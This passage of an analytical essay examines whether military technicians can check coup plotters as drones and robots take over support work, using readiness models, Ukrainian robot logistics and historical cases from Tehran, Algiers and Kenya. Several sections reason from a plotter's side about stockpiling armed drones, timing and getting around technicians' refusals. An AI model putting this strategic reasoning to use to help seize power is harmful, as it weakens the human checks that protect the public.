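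Like Taiwan, a coup plotter may lose his suppliers, in his case as soon as he acts. But he chooses the date, which a government preparing to defend itself can't do, so he can take delivery of current drones a few weeks beforehand and never hold an old stockpile.

### Forty-nine percent or eighty-nine

Suppose physical decay disables machines at a rate of p a month and obsolescence at a rate of o. If both rates stay constant, the share still ready after t months is

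R = e^(−(p + o)t)

If stored systems decay physically at a continuous rate of 2 percent a month (p) and become obsolete at 10 percent a month (o), about 49 percent are ready after six months. With physical decay alone, the figure is 89 percent. Both rates are assumptions.

| Months in storage | Ready, with both kinds of decay | Ready, with physical decay alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 98% |
| 3 | 70% | 94% |
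| 6 | 49% | 89% |
| 12 | 24% | 79% |
| 36 | 1% | 49% |

The rate o depends on what the opponent does. Russian engineers study Ukrainian drones every week and change their jamming, so o is well above zero at the front. If a frequency stays usable for three months on average, o is about 33 percent a month, and only 12 percent of the stock would be ready after six months. Against an opponent with no jammers or engineers, such as a crowd in a square, o is zero, and the right-hand column applies even to drones that would no longer work at the front.

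Soldiers loyal to the government wouldn't have to adapt during the coup if their army had recently issued them new jammers for some other war. But a plotter inside the same army could probably find out which jammers they had and refit his drones to counter them.

The formula is also wrong to treat drones as becoming obsolete one at a time, because a new jammer defeats every drone with the same radio at once. For a stockpile of one model, the 49 percent is an average of two outcomes. There is about a 55 percent chance that no countermeasure has appeared, in which case 89 percent of the drones are ready, and a 45 percent chance that one has appeared and hardly any are ready. A plotter could reduce this risk by storing drones with several kinds of radio, or some with fibre-optic cables.

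The 2 percent figure is harder to judge. It means losing about a fifth of the stock every year, which is much faster than missiles fail or batteries age in a cool store. But missiles come from factories with strict inspection. Drones soldered in a spare room might fail even faster than 2 percent implies, particularly if they are stored in a damp shed.

### What has to happen before a one-day operation

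If physical decay is the only source of losses, a plotter needs to store 226 FPV drones to have 200 ready after six months. Checking and configuring all 226 takes 75 to 132 hours, at 20 to 35 minutes each. Technicians can do this, and load the software, long before the coup and for ordinary reasons. The batteries can be charged months ahead or the night before.

Arming and transporting drones early is harder. An army could keep drones near the capital for months with live warheads fitted, but this would be dangerous and would look strange in peacetime. Munitions technicians also have checks to make before every flight. Storage therefore does least to reduce a plotter's need for the people who fit the warheads and drive the drones to the launch point. He needs them within a day or so of the attack, when they are most likely to guess what their work is for.

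If an operation is short enough, repairs, new frequencies and fresh supplies can wait until it is over. Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, on 1 June 2025, needed none of them. In *The Arsenal of Autonomy*, Hanacek and Richards describe how drones with off-the-shelf frames, improvised explosives and consumer batteries attacked five Russian air bases in a single night. People had to get the drones close to the bases first, because they could not have flown there from Ukraine. After launch, there were no drones left to service.

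Reusable machines may need people to change their batteries during an operation. A small quadcopter that flies for 20 minutes on a charge would use 72 battery packs to stay over a public square for a day, and somebody would have to swap them even if all were charged in advance. A ground robot with a day-long battery could last the day without a swap.

The longer a plotter waits, the more testing he needs. Checking 20 of 1,000 drones would give a 90 percent chance of finding at least one failure if 11 percent had failed, but only a 33 percent chance if 2 percent had. A sample shows roughly how the stock is ageing, but technicians must check every drone to find and remove all the bad ones. At five minutes each, as in Taisra's workshop, checking 1,000 drones would take about 83 hours, or two weeks' work for one person. If technicians did this every three months and repaired the failures they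 found, readiness would stay above 94 percent at the assumed rate of physical decay.

These checks would miss faulty warheads, which an army can fully test only by setting some off. They would also miss obsolescence, because nothing jams a drone's signal during a bench test. To find out whether the drones could get past the jammers in the capital, someone would have to fly one against one of those jammers.

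## How much of the support work machines can do

If machines could arm, move and service a plotter's force on the day of a coup, he would need fewer human helpers when helpers are most likely to guess his plan.

| Task | What machines do now | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Transport | Carry supplies over the last few kilometres | Load, steer and unload them |
| Charging | Docks recharge some reconnaissance drones | Plug in most other machines |
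| Battery exchange | Some docks swap batteries | Swap them on ground robots and bombers |
| Inspection | Sensors track charge and ammunition | Look for damage, tighten bolts |
| Diagnosis | Software flags some faults | Find the cause |
| Part replacement | Almost nothing | Nearly all of it |
| Arming | Remote reloading on a few robots | Fit warheads, load ammunition, clear most jams |
| Recovery of wrecks | Robots tow some broken robots | Steer the towing robot, or go out themselves |

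### Supply robots in Ukraine

Machines have taken on more of transport than of any other support work. Ukraine's ground robots made 25,143 supply and evacuation trips in August 2026, up from 7,511 in January, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Robots at work* (2026). They took ammunition, water and food to the front and brought wounded soldiers back. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Compete in Challenges Designed to Save Soldiers’ Lives* gives a total of more than 171,000 missions for the first ten months of the year, so the monthly figure had probably reached about 30,000 by the autumn. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Machines instead of people* (2026) puts the usual load at 200 to 300 kilograms. If every trip in August had carried that much, the robots would have moved 5,000 to 7,500 tonnes that month.

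The number of trips a robot survives varies a lot. A company in the 32nd Mechanized Brigade lost 38 robots in more than 500 missions, about one in every 13, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Steel instead of soldiers* (2026). A company in the 92nd Assault Brigade lost only two robots in 60 missions, one of them through its operator's mistake, its commander told Small Wars Journal (2025). If the loss rate across Ukraine's forces was between those two, Ukraine would have lost between 840 and 1,900 robots on August's trips. Some missions are far worse. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) describes a soldier who was stuck near Russian positions for 33 days. His side lost six robots trying to fetch him before a seventh brought him back alive.

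Weather also affects how much supply work robots can do. In the 3rd Separate Assault Brigade, ground robots handled up to 80 percent of supply work one summer, but their share later fell to about half because the weather worsened and the brigade was short of robots, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s war logistics go robotic in battle zones*.

When a ground robot delivers supplies, people do most of the work at either end of the trip. Frontliner's *Robotic warfare* follows one delivery by a robot called Tarhan. Mechanics put it on a trailer, and a pickup hauled it towards the front for more than an hour. Soldiers stacked nearly 200 kilograms of ammunition, water and cigarettes on it by hand. An operator dozens of kilometres away then drove it the rest of the way at about eight kilometres an hour, and the soldiers it was supplying came out to unload it. Some drone crews walk beside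 a small robot that carries their load. Suspilne's *Killzone Donbas* reports that this walk of 5 to 12 kilometres can take from a few hours to three days.

Developers want to automate more of the support work. In March 2026 the KSE Institute's *The Ukrainian Defense Technology Market* listed loading, unloading and route-finding among the priorities for ground robots. In September Bidochko still described automating these tasks as work to be done. She writes that the fleet needs people, "just fewer of them in the kill zone itself".

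Ukraine uses supply robots because Russian drones would kill human drivers. Coup plotters in a capital where there is no fighting would not face that danger. One person in a van can carry several times as much as the Tarhan supply robot, at several times the speed, so a robot that still needs its own operator would save the plotters no labour.

### Fetching the broken ones

Engineers in the 92nd Brigade welded a hook to one of their ground robots, which they call Mr. Hook, so that it could tow other robots back. CEPA's *Mechanical Medics Transform Ukraine’s Frontline* describes Mr. Hook being sent to retrieve a broken-down robot that weighed nearly 270 kilograms with its cargo. The driver needed several attempts to hook it. NextGen Defense reports a similar recovery by another robot.

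Often, though, soldiers have to retrieve a stranded robot themselves. Witcher's men first send a drone to look around, because Russian pilots land armed drones beside stranded robots and wait for someone to come. The men then drive in, attach a cable, cut the robot's track and drag it away.

Witcher and two others once went out to revive two robots that had stopped on their way to a wounded soldier. One had a cracked track full of wire and the other had an electronic fault. The men couldn't fix them, so they removed the cameras and a Starlink terminal. By then the fog had lifted and their vehicle had gone, and they had to walk 15 kilometres under the threat of drones to get out. An operator who sees only through a front camera may not know why a robot has stopped. Even if another robot had towed these two back, a mechanic would still have had to find the faults.

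### Docks, containers and reloading

Ground robots spend a lot of time waiting for their batteries to charge. A crew in the 33rd Mechanized Brigade said in Frontliner's *Supply shortages and drone threats* that a charge should last 20 kilometres but runs out much sooner in mud and snow. Recharging takes at least four hours and sometimes eight. Spare packs would avoid the wait, but someone has to swap them. Witcher imagines robots guarding the front without infantry and driving back several dozen kilometres for service, where a soldier on a motorcycle would meet them with fresh batteries.

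Automatic chargers for small reconnaissance drones are already ordinary commercial products. Police forces and industrial companies use weatherproof docks where a drone lands, recharges and takes off again with nobody there. Some docks have a mechanical arm that swaps the battery, so the drone doesn't have to wait to recharge.

Charging docks would be useful to a plotter. If recharging takes an hour, four quadcopters that can each fly for 20 minutes could take turns watching a public square 24 hours a day, using four docks powered by the building underneath. Without docks, the job would take 72 battery changes a day. Someone would have to install the docks and replace worn propellers, but could do so on an ordinary working day. Docks can't help with one-way FPV drones, which don't come back to recharge.

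A container can also launch drones with no crew beside it. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukrainian drones flew out of wooden cabins on the backs of lorries after the cabin roofs opened by remote control. People had charged, armed and packed the drones beforehand. A plotter with similar containers would still need munitions technicians, but they could finish their work elsewhere, before anyone knew where the lorries were going.

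Reloading is harder to automate than launching. Ukrainska Pravda's *Robots taking the place of soldiers* (2026) reports that when a round jams on one of Ukraine's armed ground robots, the gun is disabled until someone clears it. Engineers have begun to fit some robots with remote reloading systems, but there is no widely available way to change an empty ammunition box automatically on robots with grenade launchers. Driving and firing also shake bolts loose, so crews inspect the machine and tighten its connections after every mission.

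The Atlantic Council's *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026* describes a robot that held a position for 45 days without infantry but needed maintenance and reloading every 48 hours. That is about 22 rounds of servicing, a serious burden for an army. But a plotter who posted the same robot outside a ministry might not need to service it during a two-day coup, especially if it hardly fired.

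### Repairs on machines that no longer match the manual

People do nearly all the diagnosis and repair at the front. This work is hard to automate partly because the machines differ so much. The 92nd Brigade takes about a week to adapt a robot after the manufacturer delivers it. Witcher's mechanics cut the chassis to raise it, weld on reinforcements and test the robot by hauling logs out of a forest. A repair robot would have to work on machines that differ from the manufacturer's drawings and from one another. Ukraine's 93rd Brigade has made repairs easier for its own mechanics by installing the same control board in all its robots, one of its soldiers told Euromaidan Press.

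Jorge Rivero suggests in the Modern War Institute's *Networked for War* that workshops could use small maintenance robots, but he gives no example of one at work. Humanoid robots have begun to do simple factory jobs, such as loading metal parts into a machine, where the next part always arrives in the same place. Diagnosing a fault, such as why a muddy robot pulls to the right, is much less predictable. Forethought forecasts that robots will replace manual labourers, but for that to happen they would have to do this less predictable work too.

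### Defiant, a ship with no crew

Engineers have tried to build a ship that can go without maintenance for a long time. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) runs a programme called No Manning Required Ship (NOMARS), whose 55-metre vessel, Defiant, has no passageways for people. DARPA designed it to operate at sea for up to a year without human intervention, according to Naval News' *DARPA Releases First Official Video of NOMARS USX-1 Defiant USV* (2025). Naval Technology reports that the programme's early contracts, in 2020, included work on systems that monitor a ship's condition.

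DARPA's *NOMARS At-Sea Demo* calls reliability "the new hardest problem" once nobody is aboard to maintain the ship, and its log of the tests supports this. The uncrewed ship Defiant left Washington State on 4 September 2025 and sailed more than 1,100 nautical miles to Port Hueneme, California, in five days. After trials there, it covered another 1,000 nautical miles and reached Long Beach at the end of the month. Engineers then spent the winter making changes to improve its reliability, and it returned to the water in February 2026. The log runs to late March, and no voyage in it lasted more than about two weeks, which is a long time for a ship without a mechanic but far less than a year.

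Refuelling has gone better. At Port Hueneme, Defiant took on water in place of fuel with nobody aboard. DARPA reports that in a 2024 test with two other vessels, both had people aboard, but nobody on the receiving vessel helped with the refuelling. The vessel that supplies the fuel still has a crew. *US destroyer practices at-sea drone refueling* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the US Navy destroyer USS Chafee has since refuelled the uncrewed vessel Seahawk as practice.

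If ships like Defiant work as planned, there will be no sailors aboard to refuse an order. DARPA also lists resistance to tampering among the advantages of designing a ship without people, so sabotage would be harder. The remaining support workers would be in port or on the refuelling vessel. DARPA wants these ships to be maintainable in nearly any port, or at small yards that normally service yachts and tugs. That would help a navy whose bases might come under attack, but it would also let a plotter go to another yard if workers at the first refused to help.

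### Replacing machines without repairing them

An army can avoid some repairs by throwing damaged machines away. McCormick and Davila write for the Modern War Institute that the US Army is experimenting with a "replace, not repair" approach to cheap drones. They want technicians to compare the price of a new drone with how long a repair would take and how likely it is to work. Half an hour's work may be worthwhile for an expensive reconnaissance drone with a broken antenna, but not for a badly damaged FPV drone.

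Replacing a damaged drone instead of repairing it still leaves work near the front, because somebody has to prepare the new one. Taisra's workshop needs 20 to 35 minutes for that, about as long as it takes to replace an antenna. Replacing a ground robot that takes a week to adapt is much more work. Rivero argues that ground robots wear out faster than aerial drones because of mud, rough ground and mines, and that units without a workshop nearby will use each robot once and soon run out. Bureaucracy sometimes makes replacement easier anyway. Olexiy Severin, whose company makes the Ravlyk ground robot, told Euromaidan Press that units need so many permissions to buy an extra battery that it is easier to buy a new robot.

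When machines are disposable, much of the remaining labour moves to factories. McCormick and Davila put Ukraine's drone production at ten million a year. Matlack and colleagues give 45 minutes as the upper figure for soldering an FPV drone. If every drone took that long, soldering alone would occupy about 3,800 full-time workers, though factories with good equipment are probably faster. Each ground robot takes more work. One factory can make thirty Zmiy demining robots a day, according to UNITED24 Media. If the whole army lost robots as often as Witcher's company, a factory with that output would need about two months to replace the army's August losses.

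Factory workers have less power to stop a coup than workshop technicians do. They finish their work weeks or months before the coup, usually for the government, and have no reason to suspect anything. If they went on strike on the day of the coup, they could withhold only the machines the plotter had not yet received.

### Who maintains the maintenance robots?

If robots do the repairs, they will need repairs themselves. Suppose a machine needs m hours of maintenance for each hour it runs, and robots do a share a of that work. People do the other (1 − a)m hours. The robots run for am hours while they work, and those hours create more maintenance. If the robots need as much upkeep as the machines they look after, and people and robots divide it in the same way, the human time H per machine-hour is

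H = (1 − a)m + amH

so that

H = (1 − a)m / (1 − am)

as long as am is below 1.

Suppose a machine needs half an hour of maintenance for every hour it runs (m = 0.5), and robots can do 90% of maintenance work (a = 0.9). Without robots, people spend 30 minutes on maintenance per hour of operation. With robots, they spend three minutes maintaining the machine and about two and a half maintaining the robots, a total of 0.09 hours. Running 200 machines around the clock would therefore require 18 people on duty at any time instead of 100.

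When m = 1, automation doesn't reduce human work. The formula gives one hour of human work for any share below 100 percent, because the robots create as much work for people as they take over. If m is above 1, automation increases human work. At m = 1.5, for example, automating half the support work (a = 0.5) doubles human work from 1.5 hours to 3. Once am reaches 1, every hour of robot work creates at least another hour of robot work, so no number of robots is enough.

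Some frontline ground robots may be close to that limit. One Ukrainian unit drove a single robot for 88.5 hours over 18 trips in a month, or almost five hours a trip, according to the Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive*. A robot that survived 13 trips of that length would run for about 64 hours. If adapting it took one technician a 40-hour week, m would be about 0.6 before counting any maintenance or repairs. This estimate combines figures from three units with a guess about the technician's hours. In a city, where robots would last longer, m should be lower.

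The formula leaves out several things that could change the answer. A mechanical arm bolted to a workshop bench should break down less often than a robot that drives through minefields. If the machines have m = 1 but the repair robots need only 0.1 hours of upkeep per hour, then with a = 0.9 people do about 0.11 hours of work, and automation saves almost 90 percent. But repair robots may be slow. If they take twice as long as a person on each job, the saving in the first example, with m = 0.5, disappears.

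It also treats all hours of human work as alike. The tenth of the work that robots can't do will probably include the most unusual faults, and a force might need a radio specialist, an explosives specialist and a good mechanic to deal with them, even if each is busy for only an hour a day. More labour is needed to make the robots and their spare parts, and to replace those that an enemy destroys.

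The formula's most important omission for a coup is time. It gives a long-run average, but robots that start out in good condition can work for a while without maintenance. With m = 1 and a = 0.9, a plotter who ignored the repair robots' own upkeep would at first need only 0.1 hours of human work per machine-hour, instead of the long-run average of one hour. The repair robots would begin to fail later, perhaps after he had won. Automation that saves an army no labor over a year could therefore still let a plotter get through the first week with a tenth of the support staff he would otherwise need.

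## Whether technicians have stopped coups or made them

Air forces have always needed mechanics, armourers and radio operators on the ground, and in several coups and revolutions those people had to choose a side. Some refused to work, some fought, and in Kenya junior airmen led the coup. Many others seem to have kept working as usual. Historians of strikes have considered when a refusal to work succeeds more carefully than historians of coups have.

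### Workers who can stop everyone else

During the Second World War the economist John Dunlop worked for the American board that dealt with labour disputes, and saw how much disruption a small unofficial strike could cause. He concluded that some workers hold a strategic position, meaning "sheer bargaining power by virtue of location and position in the productive process". Later writers called this positional power. *In Search of Worker Strategy* (Moody, 2023) traces the idea from Dunlop to the historian John Womack, who insists that this power has little to do with skill. Womack's example is the cleaners in an office tower. Employers consider the job low-skilled, but office workers can't use the building for long if the cleaners stop work.

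Workers have the most leverage when stopping work would disrupt many others and they are hard to replace. *Structural Leverage at Work*, a conference paper from August 2026, distinguishes positional power, measured by how far a disruption in one occupation would spread to others, from the power that comes from scarce skills. The people who change batteries on reconnaissance drones have plenty of positional power, since the drones come down within minutes if these workers stop, but a commander can quickly replace them. Munitions technicians have both positional power and scarce skills.

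In *Carbon democracy*, the political theorist Timothy Mitchell (2009) uses a similar idea to explain how workers won political rights. He describes coal as moving through a network with many branches at each end and a single trunk in the middle. Large numbers of miners, railwaymen and dockers worked along it, and any of them could cut off a country's energy. Miners also worked in pairs underground, where managers could not watch them. Between 1881 and 1905, American coal miners went on strike about three times as often as workers in major industries generally. Mitchell argues that fear of such strikes helped push owners and politicians into accepting welfare programmes and universal suffrage.

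Oil needs fewer workers than coal to produce the same amount of energy. Underground pressure brings it to the surface, so the workers stay above ground, where managers can supervise them. Pumps and pipelines replace the railwaymen. If a strike closes one oilfield, tankers can load at another. Mitchell compares this network to an electrical grid, in which the flow can go around a blockage.

A drone force can resemble either network. If a single depot arms every drone near the capital, its staff are in the position of the railwaymen. If each battalion has its own workshop, a plotter whom one workshop refuses can go to another that knows how to service his drones.

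In the 1940s the Communist Party of Iraq looked for places where a few organized workers could stop the country. On the railways it concentrated on the repair workshops at Schalchiyyah. Mitchell quotes a history's estimate that a stoppage there of ten to fifteen days would have halted every train in Iraq. In the oilfields the party chose K3, a pumping station where two pipelines divided and that supplied the other stations with petrol. Workers shut it down in 1948 and posted guards so that no petrol could leave. The company took two weeks to end the stoppage, by surrounding the station with machine guns and armoured cars and cutting off the workers' food.

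Replacing strikers can be easier than outlasting them. When Arab workers tried to organize a strike at the refinery, port and railway in Haifa in 1936, the British authorities had naval engineers operate the trains and gave the strikers' jobs at the port and refinery to Jewish workers. The strikers held important positions, but the authorities had other people who were able and willing to do the work.

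Iran is an exception to Mitchell's contrast between coal and oil. Its oil industry employed roughly 80,000 people, about 2.3 percent of the country's 3.54 million workers, according to Weekly Worker's *The Imam, the strikers and the black, black oil*. They produced five to six million barrels a day. Tens of thousands of them went on strike in 1978 and 1979, and Jafari (2014), in *Reasons to Revolt*, concludes that the strikes paralysed the state and prepared the way for the Shah's fall. He also found that the workers knew how much disruption they could cause. *Linkages of oil and politics* (2019) cites the strikes as evidence against Mitchell's generalization, and argues that organization and ideology matter as well as material factors. The oil workers never built an independent organization, so others took power after the Shah fell.

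In *Positional Power and Propensity to Strike* (1983), the sociologist Luca Perrone tried to measure the effect of working in an Italian industry on which many other industries depended. By Moody's account, Perrone expected workers in such industries to strike more, but found that they earned somewhat more and hardly struck more often. Moody suggests that the threat of a strike alone may have been enough. If plotters likewise avoid forces whose crews they distrust, those crews have prevented coups that historians cannot count.

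### The homafaran in Tehran

The best-known revolt by military technicians took place in Tehran in February 1979. The homafaran maintained the Iranian air force's aircraft. They were civilians on contract who wore uniforms and ranked between officers and sergeants. The air force paid them well but kept them on after their contracts had ended, when they could have earned much more from private companies. Both officers and enlisted men treated them as outsiders.

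The Shah had left the country on 16 January, and Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini had returned from exile to challenge the government the Shah left behind. On 8 February members of the air force publicly saluted Khomeini, which Iran's government still re-enacts every year, according to *The Air Force salutes their leader*. About two days later, soldiers fired on technicians who were demonstrating for Khomeini at the Farahabad air base. Accounts of the number killed range from 20 to 70. Cadets, some officers and armed civilians joined the technicians, and the Imperial Guard failed to dislodge them despite its tanks and helicopters. Fighting spread through the city. On 11 February the army's commanders declared themselves neutral and called their troops back to barracks, and the government fell.

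It is less clear that the technicians decided the outcome. An article in Small Wars Journal argues that the military had already collapsed from within. Commanders had replaced the head of a division because his whole unit was in dissent, soldiers had murdered officers of the Imperial Guard, and senior generals were talking to the revolutionaries. *The Nuzhih Plot and Iranian Politics* (Gasiorowski 2002) gives an estimate that 60 percent of the armed forces' personnel deserted in late 1978 and early 1979. The technicians probably determined when the old government fell and how violently, but an intact army could have surrounded one air base and waited.

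The homafaran's technical skills also had little to do with the outcome. The Guard's helicopters do not seem to have lacked mechanics, and the technicians mattered because they fought in the capital when other people were ready to join them. They are therefore good evidence that technicians will turn against a government they work for, but much weaker evidence that technicians can bring a government down by not repairing its machines.

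### Planes that left Algiers

The aircrews in Algeria in April 1961 come closer to what Rolf had in mind. French generals had seized Algiers to stop President Charles de Gaulle from giving up the colony, and people in Paris feared that rebel paratroopers would land there next. Pilots flew more than half of the transport and fighter planes out of Algeria so that the rebels could not use them for an invasion, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database. Others faked mechanical failures. Most of the loyal conscripts stayed in their barracks and ignored the rebels' orders. Many had heard de Gaulle's appeal for resistance on transistor radios.

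The revolt ended in four days, which the reference series Country Studies attributes mainly to help from the air force and the army. Mitsuishi, in *De Gaulle's 'victoire du transistor' of 1961 against Generals' Putsch*, credits the radios and passive resistance. Ten million workers in France also held a symbolic one-hour strike. The pilots' departure made the clearest difference to the planned landing in France, because the paratroopers needed transport planes to cross the Mediterranean. It did not remove the generals from Algiers, and the conscripts' refusal to obey probably mattered more to that outcome.

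The evidence about the feigned failures is thin. Choose Democracy's *Case Study* also mentions them, but its wording is so close to the database's that the two accounts probably share a source. Both were written for readers interested in nonviolent resistance. Neither gives the number of planes or mentions the mechanics, who could have told the rebels that a plane was working. A pilot who invented a fault therefore needed the ground crew to keep quiet or the rebels not to ask them.

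A drone pilot could try the same excuse, and it would be plausible because so many small drones are faulty. But he couldn't escape with the machine, as the French pilots did when they flew their planes out of the rebels' reach. After flying a drone into a river, he would still be in the plotters' control room.

### Twenty-two stations in eleven days

Ground crews have organized much larger refusals over their own grievances. In January 1946, men of Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF) in Asia and the Middle East went on strike because the government was slow to send them home after the war. The strike began on 19 January at Drigh Road station, near Karachi. Hansard's *Disaffection incidents*, a statement in the official record of Parliament, lists 22 stations that had joined by the 29th, from Cairo to Singapore. Some stopped work for a day and others for up to five. Papers Past's *Four More Called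 Off* reports that 4,000 strikers at Seletar in Singapore went back when their commander, Sir Keith Park, assured them he was recommending faster demobilization to the Air Ministry.

*Spitfires at RAF Mauripur* (2009) explains that news of the strike travelled between stations by teleprinter, telephone and radio. Some of the strikers operated such equipment in their ordinary work, so the men could easily tell one another about the strike. Even so, by Hansard's dates the second station, Mauripur, stopped only on 22 January, three days after Drigh Road, although both were near Karachi. Eighteen of the 22 stations had stopped within a week. A coup that took two days would have been over before a second station stopped.

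(People with mobile phones could spread the news faster, if the plotters had not shut down the network.)

The airmen also had an easier problem than a crew facing a coup, because nearly all of them wanted to go home and each knew that the others did. Most of the punishments were light for what the law called mutiny. The authorities tried four men and arrested twelve others without trying them. One of the four got five years of penal servitude, two got about three months of detention, and the proceedings against the fourth were not confirmed. Soon afterwards airmen of the Royal Indian Air Force went on strike too, and nobody punished them. *The Air Force Mutiny* (2016) says the British strikes prompted the Indian ones. If Singh is right that people join when they expect others to, a strike that thousands have survived makes the next one much easier to start.

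David Duncan, who took part in the strike at Drigh Road, later wrote a history of the strikes, *Mutiny in the RAF*. In its foreword, the historian John Saville noted that the Public Record Office holds very little about events at Drigh Road. Most of what is known about how the strikers organized therefore comes from the strikers themselves.

### Kenya's armed jets

Technicians and other junior ranks can also plot coups. On 1 August 1982, airmen tried to overthrow Kenya's president, Daniel arap Moi. The Star's *How coup crackdown ruined the lives of air force officers* (2021) reports that their leader, Hezekiah Ochuka, was a senior private, and that the government later executed him along with a sergeant and two corporals. The article gives the men's ranks but not their trades, so it is uncertain how many were technicians in the strict sense, but a theory of coups built around generals would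 overlook all of them.

The Standard's *A not so secret coup and needless deaths* reports that the plot began in March among airmen at the Nanyuki base, and that the plotters went on to recruit in every unit of the air force. It also says that the authorities sent men to Nanyuki to arrest the plotters, but that the operation did not go as planned. Five months of recruiting had alerted the authorities, but the coup still went ahead.

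The junior airmen lacked pilots. A corporal ordered three pilots to bomb State House (the president's residence) and the headquarters of a paramilitary police unit, and threatened to kill them if they disobeyed, according to The Star's *Down memory lane how Moi was almost toppled in 1982* (2024). The pilots lost their nerve. But somebody had already mounted the bombs on the jets, and they could be removed only by releasing them. So the pilots agreed to fly over Nairobi as ordered and then drop the bombs on Mount Kenya, according to Mwananchi's *Abortive bombings that foiled 82 coup*.

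The Christian Science Monitor's *Kenya clears up after failed coup by Air Force*, written that week, reported instead that planes had bombed the police headquarters. The later accounts are probably right about the bombing, because the early reports were also confused about who led the coup. Government sources were then naming a colonel.

In the air, the pilots had a chance to disobey because they, not the man who had threatened them, had the controls. The armourers who mounted the bombs never had that chance. They would have had to object hours earlier, on the ground, among armed mutineers, where refusing was extremely dangerous. When a young lieutenant, Adan Mulata, declined to fly a helicopter, Ochuka ordered a firing squad to shoot him, according to Mwananchi's *Lt Gen Mulata my encounter with Ochuka who ordered my execution*. Mulata survived and retired as a general forty years later.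 A corporal who stepped in front of the mutineers to dissuade them was shot dead.

The pilots' decision spared two buildings, but the army stopped the coup. Loyal soldiers retook the radio station and crushed the revolt within about six hours. Four army helicopter pilots helped suppress it, and their missions included an attack on the Eastleigh air base, according to The Citizen's *Secrets of 1982 coup that shook Kenya*. If the rebels had held on for longer, they would have needed more pilots and would have had to threaten them too.

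Drones would have suited Ochuka better than jets. A guard can sit beside a remote pilot and watch the same picture, and will notice if the drone turns towards a mountain instead of its target. Junior technicians who could both arm and fly the drones wouldn't need to coerce a pilot. Rolf argues that support crews are a check on plotters, but in Kenya people of much the same rank as those crews plotted the coup, and it was the skilled officers who held them back.

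### Crews that did their jobs

Historians rarely write about mechanics who supply fuel during a coup, only about those who refuse, so a list of refusals can't show how often crews refuse. In Santiago on 11 September 1973, Chilean air force jets fired rockets into the presidential palace, and in Ankara in July 2016, pilots who had joined the attempted coup bombed the parliament. Ground crews had fuelled and armed those aircraft. They may have approved, been afraid or not known the target, but they did not stop the attacks. The coup in Chile succeeded and the one in Turkey failed, so a coup can fail even with a working support crew.

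In 1974, about six months after the junta took power in Chile, workers at the Rolls-Royce factory in East Kilbride, Scotland, refused to overhaul engines from the Chilean jets.

Ethiopia in 1974 offers little evidence either way. Airmen were among the soldiers whose protests weakened Emperor Haile Selassie's government that year. After late March, the commander of an airborne brigade in the capital arrested many discontented air force officers, according to Country Studies. The junior officers and privates who finally took power claimed to represent all the security forces. The arrests show one limit on positional power, since a commander with infantry can lock up people he distrusts if he doesn't need their aircraft at the time.

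The most successful refusal to work came from civilians rather than support troops. In March 1920 right-wing soldiers occupied Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp as chancellor. A general strike stopped the trains and cut off electricity, ministry officials refused to carry out his orders, and the central bank would not give him money. Kapp gave up on the fifth day. The strike was not the only cause, since many army commanders had also kept their distance from him, but he could not govern without the people who ran the country. His soldiers still had their rifles and ammunition, but the strikers and officials beat him by making the capital useless to him. This method would work as well against a plotter with drones, unless machines had replaced the officials and railway workers too.

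### Refusing to fire and refusing to repair

A soldier facing a crowd sees whom he is about to shoot. In Tehran the conscripts came from the same families and neighbourhoods as the demonstrators, and some found a relative or friend in front of them. Demonstrators kissed the soldiers and gave them flowers, which some soldiers put in the barrels of their guns. Other soldiers shot their comrades to stop them from firing. Demonstrators can't approach a technician in a locked workshop. Distance makes his part feel smaller, and probably makes it easier for him to go on working. But he is also under less pressure, because no one is throwing stones at him and he has time to think. The homafaran turned on the government even though they were not on riot duty.

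But technicians may not know enough to object. After Kenya's coup the government disbanded the whole air force on 21 August, as Nation's *How the Kenya Air Force fought back* recounts, and the crackdown ruined many airmen who had not known of the plot beforehand. The Iranian officers who plotted against Khomeini's government in 1980 deliberately kept their followers ignorant. Gasiorowski found that they had recruited about 300 people by March, organized them in cells whose members knew only a few others, and used two intelligence officers with access to personnel files to reject anyone unreliable. The government still found out, and many of the plotters' paratroopers were arrested when they arrived that July to seize an air base near Hamadan. Gasiorowski could not establish how the government learned of the plot. Someone involved may have warned it, or its own agents may have discovered the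 plan.

A refusal to fire takes effect at once. The effect of a refusal to repair depends on how much work the crew has already done. Suppose a force can run for s days after its technicians stop, the plotters need r days to replace them or force them back, and the coup takes T days. The number of days on which the force stands idle is then

min(r, T) − s

and if the result is zero or less, the refusal has no effect on the coup. Take a coup that lasts three days. The workers at the Iraqi railway workshops could not have affected it, because trains would have run for at least ten days without them. Workers with the power to stop a machine immediately, and whom it took two weeks to force back, as at K3, could have kept it idle for all three. If a drone force has half a day's worth of charged and armed machines, and the plotters can find new technicians in two days, the technicians can ground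 it for a day and a half.

Plotters can get around a technician's refusal more easily than a soldier's. They can have the machines armed in advance, as the Kenyan jets were, so that a refusal on the day of the coup comes too late. If the technician refuses weeks earlier because he suspects a plot, his commander can punish him for disobeying a lawful order, replace him and tell everyone there was never a plot. A soldier in a firing line doesn't have this problem, because the order itself tells him what he is being asked to do.

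Technicians may find it easier than riflemen to agree among themselves to refuse orders. A rifleman usually has to decide within seconds, next to the officer who gave the order. Technicians talk all day while they work, and Dunlop observed that any group that works together for long develops its own leaders and standards of conduct. The RAF strikers could also communicate by teleprinter. But even a crew whose members trust each other still has to find out whether crews elsewhere will refuse. Katy Fox-Hodess, a researcher on dockworkers cited by Moody, found that dockers could make little use of their strategic position in countries where unions were generally weak. She also found that states intervene most readily in the industries where a strike would hurt most.

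Iran's government came to power with the help of striking oil workers and rebellious technicians, and it has tried to make sure that nobody can overthrow it the same way. Middle East Forum's *Why Iran's Oil Workers Have Not Struck* argues that the government has split up the oil workforce, protected itself against lost production and put the industry under heavy guard. Internet shutdowns keep workers at different sites from coordinating, and security forces end isolated stoppages before they can reduce exports. The Forum is an American think tank hostile to the Iranian government, and the absence of a strike could have other causes. But a plotter preparing a drone force could take the same precautions with his technicians.

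## Hired, foreign and uninformed support workers

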